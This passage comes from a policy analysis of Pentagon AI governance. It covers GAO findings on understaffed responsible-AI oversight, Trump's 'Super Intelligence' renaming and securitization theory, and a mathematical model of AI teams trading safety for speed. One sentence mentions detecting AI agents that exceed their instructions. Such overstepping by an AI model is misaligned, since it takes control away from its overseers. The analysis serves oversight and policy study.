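Wood's point applies to critics of AGI planning too. A critic who says AGI takes attention from "military AI" could mean that the Pentagon should test Maven more thoroughly, teach lieutenants to distrust chatbots, or tighten the rules on autonomous weapons. These jobs need different people, and AGI planning might compete with one of them without affecting the others.

### The evidence of neglect

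The clearest evidence is GAO's report of 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the armed forces test and monitor their AI and to build trust in it. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for this work in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. Military Times reports that the council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss these problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

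KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which include testing and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field.

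The last answer is less worrying than it looks, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The four teams that had found none may have had safer systems, or may not have looked as hard. The ten projects are also fewer than 3% of the Pentagon's total, and some were at an early stage, so we cannot tell from the survey how common these problems are. The uncertainty about monitoring is more serious, because a model can pass every test and then fail when an enemy changes its camouflage, and nobody will notice unless someone is responsible for checking.

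Independent testing has suffered as well. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's remaining staff had too many programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that they thought the cuts had made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

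Most of those 173 programmes are presumably ordinary ships, aircraft and missiles, and GAO did not single out AI. But testing weapons that use AI takes more of the expertise the office lost. JASON's scientists warned in 2017 that engineers had no established way to verify deep neural networks, so testers cannot simply reuse the procedure for a new artillery shell.

Congress has tried to improve matters through section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. It requires a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, including rules for testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, which has until 1 June 2027 to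 finish the method. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, two years after the act became law.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with 400 users would be exempt from the compulsory assessment. Systems still in research or testing are also exempt. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could leave out some of the most powerful AI, which only a few people may be allowed to use.

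The timetable partly supports the critics. The Steering Committee's report on future AI is due four months before the method for assessing present AI, and the committee will expire one day before the assessments are due. But writing a forecast is quicker than testing hundreds of systems, and Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress has sometimes erred by giving agencies too little time. Congress also set up the assessment team to last longer. The team runs until the end of 2030 and must then hand its duties to a permanent part of the Pentagon, while the Steering Committee has no successor.

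### What caused the neglect

Evidence that the Pentagon neglects the AI it already uses does not show that planning for AGI is the cause. The officials and documents closest to these decisions give other reasons.

| Sign of neglect | When | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible AI council stops meeting | Late 2024 to August 2025 | Staff were writing guidance on generative AI and helping with government-wide resources on AI risk |
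| Seven of the Responsible AI Division's ten posts are empty | February 2026 | Officials did not expect to hire during a restructuring |
| The weapons-testing office loses staff | From May 2025 | Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and end redundant work |
| Assessments of major AI systems are not due until 2028 | Set in December 2025 | Congress chose the deadline |

The Steering Committee cannot have caused most of this, because Congress created it only in December 2025. By then the council had stopped meeting and started again, and the testing office had lost its staff. The committee could have contributed to the empty posts only if it had been at work by February 2026, two months before its legal deadline.

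Interest in AGI predates the committee, so it could have done harm earlier. But the Pentagon had more direct reasons to leave posts empty. In February 2025 Hegseth froze civilian hiring across the department. Filling any vacant post required his approval, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. In August 2025 he moved the AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that this would bury its work, though Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network, for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), that it let the office work faster. Hegseth could have made both decisions without any view about AGI.

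The freeze may not explain everything, since the Responsible AI Division had more than a year to recruit before the freeze began. Repeated reorganisation could be another cause. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, replaced it in 2022 with the present office, and moved that office in 2025. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of people in charge but too little clarity about who was responsible for what.

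The council's lapse is a real case of crowding out, but the cause was generative AI rather than AGI. When chatbots arrived, a small staff had to write rules for them and let the meetings lapse. Most of the people at those meetings were presumably dealing with less prominent systems, such as software that analyzes images. Someone who worries that AGI will distract officials could reasonably cite this as a precedent, because it shows how easily a new subject can displace routine work in an office with hardly any staff.

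Haste to adopt AI explains recent decisions better than planning for AGI does. On 5 June 2026, five months after Hegseth's memo, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. Basumallik and colleagues report that it ordered Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days, to rapidly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That period ended on 3 October. The method for assessing models under section 1533 is not due until June 2027, so the Pentagon could spend eight months buying models quickly before it has a standard way to judge them. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had made them worry that officials were putting rapid adoption of present AI ahead of effective governance.

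The same order combined haste with continued attention. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and required him to review it every year. Annual reviews could tighten the rules as the weapons change, or loosen them a little each time. They at least require officials who also have AGI to consider to return to the subject regularly.

Congress has not lost interest in existing systems either. Its defence act for fiscal year 2026 had nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik and colleagues discuss the five they consider most important, and only one of these, section 1535 on the Steering Committee, concerns AGI. The other four cover the assessment of models in use, secure environments where staff can experiment with AI, security standards for contractors, and autonomous weapons. If none of the remaining provisions concerns AGI, section 1535 is about one in twenty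 of the AI provisions. Counting provisions is a crude measure, because one can matter more than ten others, but the count gives little sign that AGI has distracted Congress.

Congress has added requirements on autonomous weapons each year, during the same years in which its members became interested in AGI. The act for fiscal year 2024 required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on these weapons. The 2025 act added annual reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act required notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its own rules. Both chambers' drafts for 2027 would go further. The House draft calls for procedures to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping each use of force, and the Senate draft is more detailed.

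The expectation of AGI might still have an indirect effect. Horowitz and Kahn report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Trump shortly before his second inauguration that AGI would arrive during his term. A president who believed this might push the Pentagon to hurry, and it might then test less. Both steps are plausible, and public documents would not necessarily record the president's pressure. But officials who believed AGI was imminent might also put off buying AI because today's models would soon be obsolete. We lack evidence about what Trump or Hegseth concluded, and the staff cuts and the orders to move fast explain the neglect well enough without AGI.

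### Whether stories of catastrophe distract the public

Critics of talk about existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) often make a related claim, that such talk makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about different risks. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

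The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large fall in concern about present harms would probably have shown up. This is good evidence that a frightening story about AI doesn't simply replace readers' other worries.

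The public survey is much weaker evidence about the Pentagon. A person answering a survey can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but an official with a free hour has to choose between a briefing on AGI and one on a faulty targeting system. Officials could answer such a survey exactly as the public did and still spend most of their time on AGI.

The experiments also tested a few headlines, whereas officials may hear about AGI for years from companies that want contracts. The present harms in the study were mainly social ones that many people have read about, but few people know whether the Pentagon tests its image-recognition software in snow. Public concern could still influence officials a little, since a legislator whose voters worry about present harms has some reason to ask about them.

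A better test would be to compare the calendars and agendas of the thirteen Steering Committee members before and after the committee began work, counting the hours they spent on weapons reviews, testing and AGI. Congress or GAO could also ask which staff had moved between these subjects. If reviews of autonomous weapons took longer after the committee started, and other causes such as staff cuts could not explain the delay, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.

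### Where AGI planning could compete for staff

Planning for AGI is most likely to take attention from current military AI in the Pentagon's AI office. The Steering Committee has no staff of its own and has to borrow people. The Responsible AI Division had three people in February, and at that level, lending one would take a third of its staff. The loan would not appear as an expense in the budget, but some of the division's work would later go undone, perhaps organising a council meeting.

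Representative Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative would create a larger version of the same problem, because it would need its own AI specialists and would belong to the same office, which has not filled its posts on responsible AI. People who can plan for a runaway agent can often also test a targeting model. The initiative would have an advantage in recruiting them because AGI is the more glamorous subject and the initiative would have Congress's attention.

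Congress could limit the damage by paying for new specialists and barring the initiative from taking staff from testing or oversight. It could also require the Pentagon to fill the seven empty posts first, in line with GAO's recommendation on staffing. At the earlier illustrative rate of $250,000 each, filling them would cost $1.75 million a year, about a thousandth of what the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal year 2025, so money is not the obstacle. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation but had not carried it out by 22 October.

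Some of the work of planning for AGI would also help with the military AI already in use. A team that learns to detect when an agent exceeds its instructions can use the method on agents the Pentagon has today, and officers who have practised overriding a faulty system will be better prepared for a more capable one. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much less useful to the people testing Maven. If the AI office has to choose, it can assign its few specialists to the work that helps with both and leave the forecasts to outside researchers, who already produce many.

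## Does AGI framing turn AI policy into a security matter?

Even if planning for AGI took no staff away from other work, it could change how officials think about AI. If they come to see AI as a matter of national survival, they may treat it like nuclear weapons, with classified budgets and little public debate, and extend that treatment to routine software, such as programs that predict when a truck needs repair. Critics call this securitization, a term they often apply to any alarming talk about AI, although the theory behind it defines the term more narrowly.

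### What counts as securitization

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). Securitization begins when a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a state or a nation's way of life. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can justify exceptional measures that people would not otherwise tolerate, such as secret spending or rule by decree. Buzan and colleagues require only that enough people have become willing to accept such measures, even if a government has not yet taken them.

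Suppose a minister tells parliament that foreign hackers could shut down every power station and leave the country defenceless. If the members are convinced and let the government run the electricity companies by secret order, they have securitized the power supply, which the minister's speech alone could not do.

An alarming name does not by itself turn an issue into a security matter. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson declared a "war on poverty", but he pursued it through laws and budgets that Congress debated in public. Buzan and colleagues count an issue as ordinary politics, however much money it receives, as long as people can argue about it in the usual way.

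Securitization theory does not depend on whether the threat is real, so showing that officials have securitized AI does not prove them wrong about it. Buzan and colleagues usually regard securitization as a failure of ordinary politics, but they accept that a country facing an invader may have no choice.

Armed forces are a difficult case because they already have secret programmes and special powers. A threat can become so familiar that officials no longer need to argue for exceptional treatment. The Pentagon could therefore extend military secrecy to AI without anybody making a dramatic speech, so the absence of such a speech is weaker evidence that AI policy has not become a security matter there than it would be in an education ministry.

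### The order that renamed AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered the executive branch to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises American inventors and the "limitless opportunities" of their work, and mentions no threat, adversary or danger of falling behind.

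Trump sounded equally cheerful when he told reporters that people were calling the technology "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's unpopularity, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

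Some of the language around the order was about security. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Trump and his staff suggested the new term would commit the government to speeding up AI to counter America's adversaries. That comes closer to naming a threat, but a government can want to stay ahead of its rivals without claiming that the country's survival is at stake.

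Few politicians have adopted even the new term. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*, the Washington Post found that only one in 12 online posts about AI from Republican politicians used it after the order, although almost all of Trump's allies had adopted "Gulf of America". On 8 October Trump called anyone who kept the old term "THE ENEMY!"

He has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. Lawyers doubt that it can, because an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission could not force companies to use particular wording. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, says the term is more likely to become a loyalty test. An official who writes "SI" to pass such a test may have no opinion about any threat.

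The order also brought no exceptional measures. The table shows what changed and what did not. It draws on the order, a Navy memo described in Simkins's *A ‘super’ rebrand* (2026), Marine Corps guidance in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, and the Pentagon's announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

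| | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Federal documents | New ones say "Super Intelligence" | Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording |
| Definition | The president's science adviser must propose a new one within 60 days | For now, the term covers exactly what statute calls AI |
| Navy | Commanders must check websites and presentations within 30 days and report back | Staff cite laws as Congress wrote them |
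| Marine Corps | Official writing uses the new term | Rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use |
| Pentagon AI office | Name, logo, web address and social media accounts | Programmes, solicitations and partnerships |

An earlier order, which Trump signed in June 2026, did much more about security while still calling the technology AI. The text in the Federal Register (2026) commits the government to hardening public and private computer systems and to protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order also tells agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI and asks for a month's access to new models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. This order shows more about how security thinking affects AI policy than the one about names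 does.

The new definition could matter more than the new name. The science adviser's proposal was due on 28 November, and the adviser had to consider whether "Super Intelligence" should replace the statutory definition of AI. The order calls for a definition that reflects the technology's most impressive capabilities. If Congress adopted one that covered only the most advanced systems, rules written for AI in general might no longer apply to simpler software, including some that helps soldiers find targets. Congress could avoid this by changing the name in statute and keeping the current definition.

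### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon's announcement went further than Trump's order by describing a change in "national security strategy" as well as terminology. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". He named no enemy and asked for no new powers, and one might expect a military office to talk this way about any new weapon.

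The office's work continued as before. It still supports Maven, the War Data Platform and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI hub, which had 1.7 million users according to ExecutiveGov. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a strategy in which Air Force Materiel Command adopts the new vocabulary and tells staff to follow the department's 2021 responsible-AI guidance. The safeguards that the Pentagon neglects were already in trouble before the name changed.

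The public has lost some information, however. Vincent found that the office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and his deputy, though earlier versions named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the command software that Palantir builds for the armed forces. An anonymous source told her that the previous director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

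Critics fear this kind of secrecy, but the renaming may not have caused it. The Pentagon might be hiding vacancies, or might not have finished the website. If the names are still missing after the office fills its posts, these explanations will be harder to believe.

Experts have mostly objected that the new name, "Super Intelligence," is inaccurate. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some call it more aspirational than accurate, and Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. This is a practical problem for anyone preparing for AGI, because a legislator who sees money for "Super Intelligence" in a budget cannot tell whether it will pay for a chatbot that fills in forms or for research on machines that don't yet exist. A warning about actual superintelligence could also sound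 like a slogan.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the renaming departed from the principle that people should keep control of significant decisions, and was part of an American strategy to win the AI race. Nothing in the order reduces human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Moscow would probably criticise American technology policy whatever terms it used. Still, the episode shows how a government can use a rival's boast as evidence of that rival's intentions.

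The renaming is best described as promotion, with some military language added at the Pentagon. In Trump's order, it meets none of the theory's three tests for securitization. The Pentagon's version is harder to judge because defence officials can justify secrecy without a new threat, but so far they have changed too little for the renaming to count as securitization. Promotion could make securitization easier later, since a president who calls ordinary software "Super Intelligence" may find it easier to claim that the country must control it to survive.

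### How companies sold the race to Washington

The story of an AI race with China is a better candidate. Companies have told it in Washington since 2017, and Transformer describes what they wanted in return. That year Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later rejected the warning, concluding that it was only a sales pitch.

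Defence companies had more success. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued that China and Russia would own AI if the United States did not. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. During this period, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Talk of China may not have won them these contracts, because the armed forces also had ordinary reasons to buy software that organises their data.

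Companies also used the race with China to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave the race as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. Buzan and colleagues were mainly concerned with governments that use a threat to claim extra powers, whereas these companies used one to argue against regulation.

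The Biden administration's October 2022 decision to restrict China's access to advanced chips fits the theory most closely. Transformer reports that officials acted partly because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The rules also took effect without the public comment period required for most federal regulations.

But export controls have long had that exemption, and officials publicly justified these by pointing to China's military modernisation. Much of the administration's interest in AGI also came after ChatGPT's release a month later. Fear of losing a race to AGI probably did more to sustain and tighten the controls than to start them.

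The view of AI as a race has outlasted official belief that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration nevertheless announced in 2025 that it was racing for global dominance in AI, which its advisers took to mean getting the world to use American technology. Officials could keep treating AI as a contest with China without mentioning AGI.

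Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article is fairly critical of this network, since it names CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

### The harms critics expect

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because if AGI will eventually solve every problem, almost any present harm looks acceptable. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change anyway. On his reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Someone who objects to a new gas plant then has to argue against the predicted benefits of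 a technology that does not exist.

A threat to national survival, like the promise of an enormous benefit, can seem to justify any expense, just as an unlimited loss would justify any insurance premium. Officials can resist this reasoning by asking how a particular data centre or contract would bring the benefit or prevent the disaster. AI Now complains that talk of AGI lets promoters avoid that question, whereas people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the fixes would work.

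AI Now also expects public money to flow to the few companies that control the chips and data. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration began in the 1980s in the hope of new military capabilities and out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme cost a billion dollars and did not deliver what the government had promised. AI Now exaggerates in saying that everyone regards it as a failure, because some of its research on parallel computing proved useful. But the programme is a closer precedent for a state AGI project than the atomic bomb, since it also had an open-ended goal and a foreign rival to justify it.

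Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks talk of AGI has become a kind of religious prophecy. His essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), compares it to eschatology, the theology of the end of the world. He finds contradictions in a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and others, in which AI brings both order and chaos and leaves leaders both ignorant and certain. Lindsay argues that such a story can justify any policy, because in logic anything follows from a contradiction.

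Lindsay's logic is sound, but the book may not contradict itself. A technology can strengthen one country's government while destabilising relations between countries, and a writer who lists both dominance and disaster as possible outcomes is expressing uncertainty. His point works better as a warning about how people use such lists, because an official can justify a bigger budget by citing either the possibility that AI makes America supreme or the possibility that it destroys America.

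Lindsay also points out that arms makers and procurement offices gain from warning of a Chinese victory, while AI companies gain from safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. He uses "securitization" more loosely than Buzan and colleagues, to mean exaggerating a threat out of self-interest. His example is cybersecurity, where people talk about catastrophic attacks although espionage is far more common. He puts the chance of AGI by 2030, or even 2041, at approximately zero. Few forecasters would agree, but his argument about incentives does not depend on that figure, because a company can exaggerate a real danger.

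Deference to companies' forecasts is harder to avoid. Only the developers know what their unreleased models can do, and the European officials in RAND's exercises had to rely on a developer's word. Classifying the evidence would make this worse, because independent researchers could no longer challenge a company's claims, and the official judging those claims might run a programme that depended on them.

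Secrecy would also weaken oversight by legislators and auditors. GAO was able to publish its finding that seven of ten posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division were empty. If the same division worked on a classified AGI project, GAO might still find the vacancies, but fewer members of Congress would hear about them and voters would not. So far, the June order suggests that a security concern can also increase oversight, since it directed agencies to examine advanced models more closely, but outsiders may not be able to learn what the agencies find.

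### When AI is a security matter

Some of the risks do belong with security agencies. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights can bribe an engineer or break into a supplier, and the company may have no way to anticipate it. An agency that watches foreign spies can warn the company, but usually cannot publish how it knows. Secrecy is also reasonable when a team tests whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, because a full account of the tests could help an attacker.

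Security agencies have more money and cleared staff for this work than most civilian AI offices. They are also used to doubting what they are told. For example, one official dismissed Altman's talk of a Chinese AGI project as a sales pitch.

Security agencies also have conflicts of interest. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it could use the flaw for spying. After hackers stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that found a similar weakness in a widely used AI model might also prefer to keep it secret. Most AI policy also gains nothing from secrecy. For example, parents need to know how an AI system that marks their child's school essays works, and telling them doesn't help a foreign enemy.

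Britain has tried putting security first in a civilian body. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had done some work on bias before, so critics who expected the new name to narrow its agenda were partly right.

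Kyle had said that the institute's work would not change, which was roughly true except for its work on bias. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. It also kept studying AI's effects on society. Its researchers helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions, and published the results. Its testing software remained free for anyone to use.

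AGI may have had little to do with the new name. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and its government was eager to present AI as a source of growth. Dropping bias as a topic also suited the new American administration, which disliked the subject.

The British government reduced the institute's remit along with a one-word change, whereas the American government kept the same rules under an entirely new vocabulary. The institute stayed in the science and technology department, where a minister answers to Parliament for its work, so the word "security" did not bring military control. Britain's data protection and equality regulators could still act against discriminatory AI, but they lacked the institute's access to companies' unreleased models.

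## Does preparing for AGI fuel a race?

A government can alarm a rival even if it keeps its AI policy in civilian hands and open to debate, as Britain largely has. Chinese planners have to guess what American officials intend from budgets, data centres and speeches. If they guess wrong and speed up their own AGI work, American officials may take this as proof that China was racing all along.

This is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. He traced it to ambiguity, since a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack will assume the worst. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, includes differing views on how AI changes the dilemma. Sarah Kreps thinks AI makes it worse because outsiders can count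 missiles but cannot easily see progress in private code and data. Miles Brundage worries more about what rivals do to keep up with each other.

### How preparation could speed a race

A visible state AGI project is the most direct way that preparation could fuel a race. It would need enormous data centres and new power supplies, and the founding text of the Commission's version would have included the word "racing". Smaller measures can also alarm a rival, even defensive ones such as protecting data centres from attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that even rumours of heavy fortification could make other states fear a project that nobody could stop, and they recommend formal understandings not to fortify. Screening orders for synthetic DNA gives Beijing much less reason to worry.

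Rhetoric can also fuel a race, even without any spending. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes first place decides everything will see coming second as a threat to its survival, and will conclude that it has to race or find a way to stop the leader.

Officials can also draw large conclusions from slight evidence. In Beall (2025), *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year address in 2018 and noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He called the book "a very clear sign" to the Pentagon's leadership of what was at stake. He may have been right, but Chinese officials could find far more alarming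 material in any week of American speeches.

The other route is pressure to cut safety work. Brundage finds that companies already face this pressure. Developers once held back finished models for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. He thinks better testing methods explain some of the change, but not all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. Commercial rivalry produced this haste without government pressure. Government preparation would add to it only if officials pressed companies to move faster or convinced them that China was about to take the lead.

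### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

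Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how far a team can catch up by cutting precautions. If the weakest possible team dropped all its precautions while the strongest kept all of its own, the weakest could draw level when μ is 1 but close only half the gap when μ is 2.

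Suppose μ and *e* are both 1, and neither of two teams knows how capable either team is. If both set safety at 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. If one then cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the gain is about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the loss is about 0.005. Both teams therefore have a reason to keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would have done better by staying at 0.8.

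With *n* teams and no information about capabilities, the same reasoning gives

s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both make disaster likelier.

How much risk the teams take depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take more risks. If all the teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader who is barely ahead has to abandon nearly all its precautions to stay there. The table gives the probability of disaster in four cases, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

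| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising.

### What the model implies for monitoring rivals

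Watching a rival's progress is one of the cheapest ways to prepare for AGI. Congress has told the Steering Committee to do it, and Representative Harrigan wants a permanent cell of analysts for it. But a report that China is close behind could persuade American companies to shorten their testing, while one that put China years behind could let them slow down. In the model, the average danger across all possible gaps between the teams is higher when they have complete information than when they have none.

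In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers did not know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now have a much better idea of what their next model will do, so complete ignorance is no longer a realistic case. The relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table, where the case against monitoring is weaker. Learning about rivals makes no difference in the first row, raises the danger in the second and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile.

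Who gets the information also matters. In the model, every team learns the same facts at the same time, but a Pentagon intelligence report would go to officials, who could keep it from the managers deciding how long to test an AI system or leak an alarming version to win a budget fight. The model does not cover false information, although the "missile gap" of the 1950s is an obvious precedent.

Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when states are likely to misjudge each other, and that quick, fairly open progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. Kreps fears a war that starts from a miscalculation, whereas the model describes an accident caused by haste, so the same disclosure could make the war less likely and the accident more likely. Her proposal also depends on rivals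 being willing to show their progress, and racing gives them a reason to hide it.

The model assigns capability by chance, so a government cannot speed up its team by spending more, which is what critics of a crash programme fear most. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas in practice an AI system that reliably follows instructions is also easier to sell. It covers one race with one winner, and leaves out sabotage, war and small accidents that could warn everybody before a large one. All the teams dislike each other equally, a simplification that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. These simplifications make the percentages of little use as forecasts, but the model is useful for seeing which changes work against each other.

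For example, a crash programme might merge several American companies into one project, and having fewer teams usually reduces the danger. Going from five teams to two cuts the modelled probability of disaster from 60% to zero when there is no information, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. But if the merger frightened Beijing so much that enmity rose to 1, the probability would be 50% and most of the benefit would be lost.

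### If superintelligence would be decisive

Many people who want the United States to race believe that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about survival. They argue that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions.

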